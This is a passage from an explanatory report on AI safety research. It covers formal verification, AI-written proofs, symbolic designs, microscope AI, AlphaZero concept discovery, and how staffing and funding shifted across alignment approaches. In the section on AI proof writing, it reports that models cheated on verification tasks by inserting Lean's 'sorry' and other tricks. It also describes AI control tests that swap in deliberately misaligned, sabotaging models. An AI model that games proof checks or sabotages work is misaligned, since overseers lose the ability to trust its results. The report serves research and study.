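ARIA dropped one part of the programme because it expected commercial models to do the same job. This made the proof tools more useful, so the decision doesn't count against formal proof.

The later change to the applications part matters more for AI safety. ARIA had hoped to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper with much less risk than through an ordinary chatbot. This plan assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous models openly available. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the rapid progress of AI had proved that assumption false.

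Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis (May 2026), Ammann added that governments had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. She set a new aim of making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

Cybersecurity suits formal proof because much of what has to be modelled is already software. Ammann mentions HACMS, an earlier programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood long attacks by security testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But the work needed for a proof had always grown quickly with the size of the system, and Ammann hopes AI can change that.

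Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall, software that controls which messages can enter a network. Power stations and air traffic control systems now use the internet for connections that once ran over private wires, so a good firewall would protect them from many attacks. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme offers money to teams that work in eight-week cycles to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team then attacks each system, which is sensible because an attacker might find a weakness that the specification missed.

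In this report's terms, cybersecurity has partly absorbed guaranteed safe AI. A verified firewall could keep a hostile AI out of a power station, but it wouldn't limit the AI elsewhere. The original gatekeeper was supposed to control what the AI itself could do. ARIA hasn't refuted that idea, and Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to physical systems such as energy networks.

### How well AI writes proofs

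Progress has been fastest on the part of verification that Tegmark and Omohundro thought AI could automate. Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues tested "vericoding", in which a language model must write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification.

One task is to add two binary numbers, each written as a list of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the answer to be a list of 0s and 1s whose value equals the sum of the two inputs. The model writes the program and proof, a checker reports any errors, and the model can try again. It gets five attempts on most tasks.

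The tests used three verification systems. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that fills in many proof steps automatically. Verus is a similar verifier for the programming language Rust. Lean, which many mathematicians use, usually needs more detailed proofs. The table also includes DafnyBench, an easier test in which the model receives a finished program and supplies only the missing hints for the verifier.

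| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DafnyBench, original study | 68% |
| DafnyBench, best single model in 2025 | 89% |
| DafnyBench, solved by at least one model in 2025 | 96% |
| Vericoding in Dafny | 82% |
| Vericoding in Verus | 44% |
| Vericoding in Lean | 27% |

The two 2025 figures for DafnyBench come from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that examines the same experiments. It warns that DafnyBench doesn't fully test whether a model can repair a bad specification or write proofs within a large software project. Most of the vericoding tasks also needed only one function, so a high score doesn't mean AI can verify an operating system.

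These scores are from 2025, and today's models would probably do better. AI has also improved quickly at proving mathematical theorems, which requires many of the same skills. Bursuc and colleagues report that Seed-Prover, a system from August 2025, produced computer-checkable proofs for 78.1% of a collection of past mathematics olympiad problems.

The amount of software that needs checking is growing too. Ammann cites a 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology program by itself, a job that would have taken engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She argues that AI now produces code much faster than people can check whether it is correct.

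Bursuc and colleagues also had to look for cheating. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a proof, which is useful for drafts but would let a model skip the work. They wrote software to catch this and other tricks they had seen models use.

### Cheaper proofs and better specifications

Some of the specifications were faulty. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of those that AI had translated between languages and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Either the translation had dropped a requirement or the original author had left one out. For example, if the binary addition task required only a list of 0s and 1s, a program that always answered 0 would pass. A better proof-writing AI would satisfy such a specification more easily without producing a more useful program.

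Making proofs easier to produce therefore removes only one of the obstacles that kept formal verification niche. As AI writes more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools that help people check them. Such a tool might prompt the designers of the cash machine to specify what should happen when a customer tries to withdraw −50. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also compare two possible specifications and find a case where they differ.

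This should help when people recognise the right answer once they see the case. A bank knows immediately that a negative withdrawal is wrong. It is harder to decide how much risk a power company may take to lower its customers' bills, because the customers may disagree. Better proof writing would not settle such disagreements. ARIA has funded social scientists to study how people could settle them fairly.

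People also need to know that a proof applies to the system they are using. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the company is running the version it verified. Ammann lists this among the remaining problems, along with how a company could let outsiders check a proof without revealing its secrets.

AI can help write specifications, but a proof checker offers no protection if the AI gets one wrong. The checker will reject an invalid proof from even the most deceptive AI, but it will accept a valid proof that a program meets a useless specification. People therefore still have to read the specification, even if they leave the proof to the checker.

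## Symbolic designs and learning from a model without deploying it

Proofs are easiest to write about code whose steps people can follow. For several decades, many researchers tried to build whole AI systems from such code. In their approach, called symbolic AI, people write down knowledge as statements and rules, and a program applies them.

Suppose a pharmacy's advice program has three rules:

1. If a patient takes warfarin, the patient takes a blood thinner.
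2. If a patient takes a blood thinner, aspirin is unsafe for that patient.
3. If a patient has a headache and no rule says aspirin is unsafe, recommend aspirin.

If a patient with a headache takes warfarin, the program infers from the first two rules that aspirin is unsafe and doesn't recommend it. A pharmacist can check each step and correct a mistake by editing one line.

The safety argument for symbolic AI is that people can read what the system relies on before they use it, and correct anything that is wrong. Developers can't read a neural network this way, so they mostly have to judge it by its behaviour.

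### Why learning won

If the patient's record says "Coumadin", a brand name for warfarin, the first rule doesn't apply and the program recommends aspirin. Researchers call such systems brittle because they fail on cases even slightly different from what their designers expected. Somebody could add a rule for Coumadin, but the program would still miss other brand names, misspellings and patients' own descriptions, such as "the pill for my heart".

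Writing the rules also takes a lot of work. A pharmacy with 1,000 drugs has 499,500 possible pairs to consider, even ignoring doses. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Its staff entered millions of statements over several decades, but language models acquired much broader abilities from text that people had written for other reasons.

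Chess followed the same pattern. Early chess programs used human knowledge and beat the best players largely by calculating far more positions. AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from any human games.

Researchers abandoned rule-based systems because they were too weak, which doesn't refute the safety argument for them. A language model could now write many of the rules. But somebody would still have to read them, and a large rule system can be as hard to understand as a neural network. For example, a pharmacist who adds an exception for heart patients to a system of 100,000 rules might unknowingly cancel a warning that somebody wrote years earlier, even though each rule is clear by itself.

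### Learnt knowledge in an explicit form

Eric Drexler, who proposed building AI as a collection of bounded services, also suggested a way to keep some of the structure of symbolic AI without writing its knowledge by hand. His report *QNRs* (2021) describes "quasilinguistic neural representations". Each is a network of linked items, like a diagram of a sentence, but the items are embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network learns, and items with similar meanings have similar lists.

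In the pharmacy, one item might stand for warfarin and another for aspirin, with a link marking them as dangerous together. "Coumadin" would have nearly the same embedding as "warfarin", so the warning would still apply. Embeddings can also record differences that are hard to put into words, such as those between two faces.

In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler argues that AI systems will probably keep much of their knowledge in large shared stores of this kind. Large language models have memorised details such as the first 824 digits of π, which would be more efficient and reliable to look up. A shared store would also help with safety, because people could find a wrong entry and correct it for every system that uses the store, without retraining any of them. Drexler admits that some entries might remain largely opaque. People could tell, for example, that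 an entry was about stars rather than molecules, but not what information about stars it contained.

A commenter objected that making one part of a system readable may not help if the system can still do everything an ordinary network can, because training will push whatever people can't understand into the unconstrained parts. Drexler replied that the commenter was picturing a single agent that learns everything for itself. He expects many systems to draw on the shared store, each with only the resources its task needs. They could still use opaque networks for skills such as conversation.

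His reply works if the systems are limited, but language models turned out to be general. Developers now often connect them to searchable collections of documents. People can correct those documents, but the model still has a great deal of knowledge of its own and may rely on that instead.

### Cognitive emulation

The AI company Conjecture tried to make a system's reasoning readable as well as its knowledge. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the company said it would aim for "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", which it considered much simpler than full alignment and a useful step towards it. The explainer *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* says such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". People could then follow its reasoning and predict its limits.

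Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* proposes assembling a system from components instead of training one very powerful model and building agents on top of it. Developers would use language models sparingly and only for specific tasks, and would begin by automating existing workflows. The approach resembles Drexler's services, but also requires each step to be one a person could have taken.

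One reader of the announcement on LessWrong complained that the plan was disconnected from other safety work and would matter only if Conjecture were extraordinarily successful. Another saw that difference as an advantage, since nobody knew how to solve alignment. Conjecture does not appear to have published evidence that a system built this way can match a general-purpose model, so the proposal seems untested rather than refuted. It also has the same commercial problem as tool AI, because a company that limits its system to humanlike steps gives up whatever the system could do in other ways.

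### Extracting a program from a network

A different approach is to let a neural network learn in the ordinary way and then turn the result into code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this automatically for small networks with a method called MIPS. This is the work behind the adding program that Max Tegmark's group proved correct. The networks read a list one item at a time and keep a short memory, which is itself a list of numbers. MIPS has four steps:

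1. It searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the network's numbers without changing what the network does.
3. It looks for a pattern in the memory. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the network may be storing whole numbers in disguise.
4. It lists how the memory changes with each input, finds the shortest formulas that fit, and writes them as a Python program.

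When a network learnt to add binary numbers, its memory fell into four tight clusters, enough to store two binary digits. MIPS turned this into two formulas:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, and b is the digit carried over from the previous column. The first formula gives 1 if an odd number of the three digits are 1, and the second carries a 1 if at least two of them are. This is how children learn to add in columns, and the network learned it without being given a rule for carrying.

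Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 simple tasks with lists of numbers, and it produced a perfect program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw examples and had three attempts at each task, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The researchers had already removed every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on about half the tasks even though it had a working network for each one.

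MIPS sometimes failed narrowly, when noise in a network's memory put a few wrong entries in the list of changes so that no simple formula fitted the list. It also failed when a network stored a continuous quantity, as networks did when they had to report the most common number so far.

The extracted code was not always readable either. One network learnt to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplification step, the program included these lines:

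```
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_d = -b + e - x + 472
y = -d + 483
```

The program gives the right answers, but few people would guess what it does. After simplification, the last line became `y = a + b + c + d + e`, where the letters are the last five numbers. If a 14-line program can make something this simple hard to see, people could learn very little from a program extracted from a language model, even if it is explicit.

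Such a program would also be enormous. The largest memory in these experiments held 81 numbers, and Michaud and colleagues left larger networks and transformers, the type of network used for language models, to future work. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) takes up part of that work. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one, is only one part of a transformer.

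### Microscope AI

People might not need to deploy a neural network if they mainly want to know what it has discovered. This is the idea behind microscope AI, which Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). The account is Hubinger's interpretation of Olah's views. Olah then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, and he later co-founded Anthropic.

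Developers would train a network to predict data, then study its internal workings and use what they learnt to make decisions. The network would never act. For example, chemists could train a network to predict which compounds kill a bacterium, then look inside it for the chemical property it relies on, and design and test a drug themselves.

A tool or an oracle is useful because of its output. Olah's example is Google Translate, which gives people translations. A microscope would instead give them what the program learned about language by learning to translate. Since nobody acts on the network's answers, it cannot influence people through them.

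A network could still mislead people if its internals looked harmless but were not. According to Hubinger, interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, is most useful when a network isn't trying to deceive the people studying it. According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), microscope AI involves verifying that the model isn't performing any optimisation of its own. That check also needs good interpretability, so the design's safety case and its usefulness depend on the same unsolved problem.

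Olah was unusually optimistic about solving it. He thought people could eventually translate a whole network into code they understood, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. He had also noticed that better image-recognition networks often had clearer concepts than weaker ones. He expected this trend to continue until networks reached about human level. Beyond that, he expected their concepts to remain clear but become increasingly alien.

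He was less optimistic about competition and agreed with most of Gwern's argument that agents would win. His main hope for interpretability was that developers could use it to find faults in models before releasing them. Microscopes might still be practical if the leading developers were far ahead of everyone else and could wait. One commenter in the LessWrong thread on abandoned ideas expects most developers to turn to something like microscope AI once their next training run seems dangerous and they don't know how to control it.

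### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn alien concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many of AlphaZero's internal patterns matched human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts that people did not have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

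AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. For each position, Schut and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity along the continuation it preferred and along worse ones. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ is the activity along a worse one. The dot means multiplying each number in z by its weight and adding the results. They kept as many weights as possible at zero, so that v would pick out a single reason for preferring the better plan. Each v was a candidate concept.

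They filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Can another player learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new?** They checked whether they could reconstruct the concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

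Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests.

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) names the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, without explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

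| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for White to give up the queen later and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the teaching and two of four new ones afterwards.

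Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it was so small. They also say that the puzzles may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out. The researchers did test the earlier version of AlphaZero this way, and it improved much more when it learnt from the concept's positions than from random ones.

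The experiment is good evidence that a network's internal activity can be used to lead people to knowledge they lack. That activity determined which puzzles the grandmasters saw, but they learnt from the moves AlphaZero recommended, much as they might from a tool, rather than by looking inside the network. Even the researchers found it hard to explain exactly what the positions for one concept had in common. A safety inspector would need that explanation, although a player can use the concept without it.

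### From chess to language models

Researchers can already find some kinds of knowledge inside language models, often by using a probe, a simple formula that detects a concept from a model's internal activity. Michaud and colleagues cite work that found geographic information and signs of whether a statement is true. But researchers have to choose the concept before training a probe, so probes are better at confirming that a model has learnt something people already know than at finding something new.

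Other methods split a model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns without anyone specifying in advance what to look for, and a second language model can suggest a label for each. But the labels have to use existing words. Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new concept will resemble old ones, so an automatic label could make an unfamiliar idea look familiar.

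AlphaZero was also easier to learn from than a language model would be. Its search supplied pairs of better and worse plans, and was strong enough that its choice could serve as the right answer. There is no comparable source of right answers for checking a language model's ideas about medicine or politics. It is also harder to tell which of those ideas are new, because a language model learns from human writing, whereas AlphaZero did not learn from human games.

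In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities set out what the field had yet to solve. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the grandmaster experiment with a language model, by finding an idea in the model that experts lacked and showing that they could learn it.

Language models produce new code and machine-checked proofs, which some people count as a form of microscope AI. Mathematicians can learn from such a proof, but they are learning from the model's output, so they are using the model as a tool. The proof also doesn't show what else the model has learnt.

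Interpretability researchers have adopted much of the original idea for a different purpose. Developers look inside models to find faults before and after release, which was Olah's main hope in 2019. Finding even one dangerous pattern helps with this. But a company that only studied a model, using it as a microscope, would have to recover enough knowledge to make up for everything the model could have done if allowed to act.

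## How far funding and fashion explain the shifts

Commercial pressure helps to explain why few people pursued microscope AI. Some researchers argue more broadly that people abandoned sound older approaches for work that was easy to fund, publish and test. They could be right that money and prestige drew people away and still be wrong about the older ideas, which might have failed anyway.

### Searching under the streetlight

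John Wentworth, who helped prove the theorem about natural latents, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most alignment researchers work on easy problems when they should work on the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, each with a few months to spend on a problem. Alice tries to work out how to get a model to reveal what it knows. She learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is very hard to measure whether Bob's work makes a disaster less likely, but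 easy to see that he has produced something.

This kind of selection can have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, half of those on the hard problem leave because they have nothing to show, while only a tenth of the others leave. After four years, about 3 people remain on the hard problem and 33 on the easy one. The result would be the same whether or not the hard problem was worth solving.

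Wentworth describes a similar effect inside companies, where a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt the views of whichever safety thinker seems to permit racing. He also thinks that newcomers who see no way to start on the hard problems turn to something easier and justify the choice afterwards. He blames this partly on recruitment through effective altruism student clubs. In his view, the hard problems need people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, preferably in a community of their own.

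Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on. He doesn't argue otherwise himself, but refers readers to other essays that do. In one of them, Soares argues that many current proposals neglect a central danger, which is that a system's abilities may suddenly improve and the properties that had kept it aligned may then break.

Reviewers later disagreed about Wentworth's essay. One thought that much of what he criticises is "correct prioritization by tractability", and that he was wrong about the technical background of people in a leading training programme. Another found his account of selection and flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity.

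Selection for visible progress seems plausible as a general account of the shifts, but it explains the decline of some older approaches badly. Research on impact measures slowed even though it had formulas, gridworlds and a steady supply of publishable results, the kind of progress that helps researchers keep their jobs. The effect Wentworth describes inside companies fits tool AI and myopic training better, since both require a developer to accept a less capable product.

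### AE Studio's search for neglected ideas

AE Studio, a design consultancy, funds its own research on neglected alignment approaches with money from its other business, so it can try ideas that a grant-maker might refuse. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) describes its programme as trying many quick, high-variance ideas that could prove useful even if powerful AI arrives soon. The consultancy also works with theorists who need engineers.

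However, a neglected approach may be new. AE Studio's early list included brain–computer interfaces, and one of its main projects is self-other overlap, a training method that aims to make a model less deceptive by having it represent itself and others in similar ways. The consultancy did express interest in helping with provably safe designs, though it thought they seemed less competitive. In the discussion of its plans, AE Studio also accepted that some approaches are neglected for a good reason.

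AE Studio looks especially for what it calls "negative alignment taxes", methods that make a system both safer and more capable. Companies would have a strong reason to adopt such methods. But this test would exclude most of the approaches in this report, because quantilizers, impact penalties and MONA all give up some performance for safety.

AE Studio has also surveyed alignment researchers. A survey can show how many of them think an approach deserves more work, which is useful evidence about whether the approach is neglected. It is weaker evidence about why, since a researcher may call an idea promising and still have a good reason not to work on it.

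### The case that researchers followed the evidence

The rival explanation is that researchers moved because better work became possible. When Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015, nobody could test a safety method on a general-purpose AI system, because none existed. Language models made such tests possible. For example, in work they call AI control, researchers at Redwood Research test the safety procedures that a company might use. They secretly replace the company's model with a deliberately misaligned one, which must be capable of attempting sabotage, and see whether the procedures catch it before it causes a simulated catastrophe.

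Many older ideas, including quantilizers, utility indifference and impact measures, had also run into the technical problems described in earlier sections. Those problems gave researchers enough reason to move to approaches that were still producing answers, whether or not those approaches were fashionable.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that basically all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and that progress in alignment will probably be too. On this view, theorists were unlikely to solve the problem however much money they had.

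Timelines also matter, because somebody who expects AGI within a few years will prefer a method that works on existing systems to one that requires a new kind of AI. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, published in 2023, describes the field's unplanned strategy as combining a dozen methods that work on weaker systems and hoping that they are enough. Its list includes confining the AI and training it myopically, so some older ideas survived as part of the combination.

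This explanation has its own weakness, because the timing does not fit. Few researchers ever took up quantilizers, and MIRI moved much of its effort away from agent foundations in early 2017, years before anyone could run useful safety experiments on language models. So the chance to run such experiments did not cause those decisions. The argument from past progress in deep learning is also less convincing for safety than for performance, because engineers can keep trying hacks until a model scores well but may not get a second attempt after a catastrophe.

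### Counting the researchers

The best public data on staffing come from yearly "shallow reviews", which list active lines of research and, for many of them, estimate the number of full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). The table compares the first two editions, and a question mark means the compilers were unsure.

| Line of research | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a model's outputs by further training, including RLHF | About 1,000 | 1,000+ |
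| Testing what models can and will do | About 63 | 100+ |
| Working out how networks compute their answers | 80? | 100+ |
| AI control at Redwood Research | 10? | 9 |
| Formal proof and guaranteed safe AI | 6? | 10–50 |
| Assistance games and reward learning | ? | 10+ |
| Quantilizers and other mild optimisation | 2? | ? |
| Conjecture's cognitive emulation | 11? | 1–10 |
| Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents | 2 | 3 |
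| Formal theories of corrigibility | 3 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions, including natural latents | 2? | 1–10 |

The low ends of the 2024 estimates add up to about 1,200 people for the first four lines of work and 26 for the rest. Even if the compilers missed three-quarters of the people on the older approaches, the gap would still be very large. But most of the 1,200 are employees who train commercial models, and companies would have needed many of them even if nobody had worried about safety. Control, a newer line that draws a lot of attention, had only about nine people.

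The table also starts too late to record most of the departures. Impact measures have no entry of their own in either main list, because researchers had largely moved on before the first edition. The 2023 edition lists some of their inventors under other work. Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, appears under work on steering language models through their internal activity, and Stuart Armstrong appears under a project to help AI extend what it has learnt to new situations. Between 2023 and 2024, most of the older lines of research with comparable figures held steady or grew.

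For 2025, Arb Research, which produced that year's edition, puts the first line at more than 500 people "in some sense". *Methodology*, the notes to the same edition, says the field is growing by about 20% a year, so this figure can't mean that half the people left. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) counts 2 to 20 people working on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, down from 10 to 50 the year before. The entry named eight researchers in 2024 and three in 2025, so the compilers may have drawn the boundary differently.

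There are other reasons to treat all these figures as rough:

- The compilers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, using public information.
- The 2023 edition warned that it probably contained more than ten false claims. A reader replied that one group had four to eight full-time members, depending on how one counted slices of doctoral students' time.
- The 2025 edition reorganised its categories, which makes comparison with earlier years harder.
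- A comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) reported that one entry, apparently AE Studio's, gave three invented titles and cited a critique that did not exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had written them.

The compilers also say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody can already write a paper about. That is the bias Wentworth complains of. A theorist who spends a year failing to solve a hard problem may not appear in the count, so the reviews probably understate the number of people doing the kind of work Wentworth wants.

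Counting lines of research instead of people shows a similar pattern. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 24 lines to the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 to the difficulty of keeping an AI correctable. Many people also moved from technical research into policy or started there. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts 489 full-time equivalents at 45 organisations working on subjects such as governance and advocacy, with faster growth since about 2023. This move into policy fits a shortage of time better than a preference for easily tested work.

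### Where the money went

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* also collects the funding that organisations had announced for 2023 and 2024.

| Recipient or line of research | Announced funding |
|---|---|
| Formal proof and guaranteed safe AI | More than $10 million |
| FAR AI, which studies robustness and interpretability | $10.3 million |
| AI control at Redwood Research | $6.4 million |
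| Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents | $123,000 |
| A small group formalising ideas from agent foundations | $60,000 |

These figures support part of the complaint. Redwood's funding comes to about $711,000 per researcher, compared with $41,000 for Kosoy's group. Experiments on language models need computing power, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The 2023 edition lists one researcher, Rubi Hudson, working on how to stop predictors from making self-fulfilling forecasts, with $33,200 in funding.

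But funders did support some of the older approaches. Formal proof received as much money as some of the most popular lines of research, largely from the British government, and Canada and Germany have since backed LawZero. Britain's ARIA has also paid the theorist Kosoy for work on guaranteed safe AI.

Assistance games had a wealthy backer for years. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley received $12.2 million in 2021, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided most of the centre's funding. Most experiments still stayed small until AssistanceZero, so the main obstacle in this case seems to have been technical. The 2024 edition lists only "more than $1,500" for the same line of research. The earlier figure covered the centre's whole budget, while the later one covered only what the compilers could find, so readers can conclude little from a missing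 grant.

The 2025 edition dropped funding figures. *Methodology* instead points readers to other guides to the field, including Coefficient Giving's request for proposals and the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers may change their plans to fit such calls. The calls show what funders want to support, but not who was turned down or who saw the list of topics and never applied.

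### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Staff counts and funding totals show where people and money went but not why, because both explanations predict that staff will gather around work that produces results. Refused grant applications would be more useful, especially if the funder recorded its reasons. The complaint about funding would be supported if the funder judged an idea sound but too slow to show progress, and the rival view would be supported if the funder cited an unsolved technical flaw. It would also help to know whether the same funder had accepted equally serious flaws in more popular work.

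Researchers' explanations written when they changed direction are better evidence than their later recollections. When MIRI closed its agent foundations team, its leaders cited their judgment of the research, but money was a real obstacle for Abram Demski, who wanted to continue. The two accounts are compatible, since an employer that doubts an idea can stop paying researchers to work on it.

Such statements would not settle the matter for Wentworth, who expects people who have flinched from a hard problem to produce one rationalisation after another. That makes his account of flinching difficult to test by asking people, but his account of selection is easier to check. If that account is right, researchers with secure funding should stay with hard problems longer than equally able colleagues who must renew a grant every year. A funder could test this by giving some theorists five-year grants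 and others one-year grants, then comparing what they work on.

LawZero will also provide a test of whether a shortage of money held back safe predictors, because it will soon have resources that earlier work on the idea lacked. If it still can't find a reliable way to separate facts from claims in its training data, money was probably not the obstacle.
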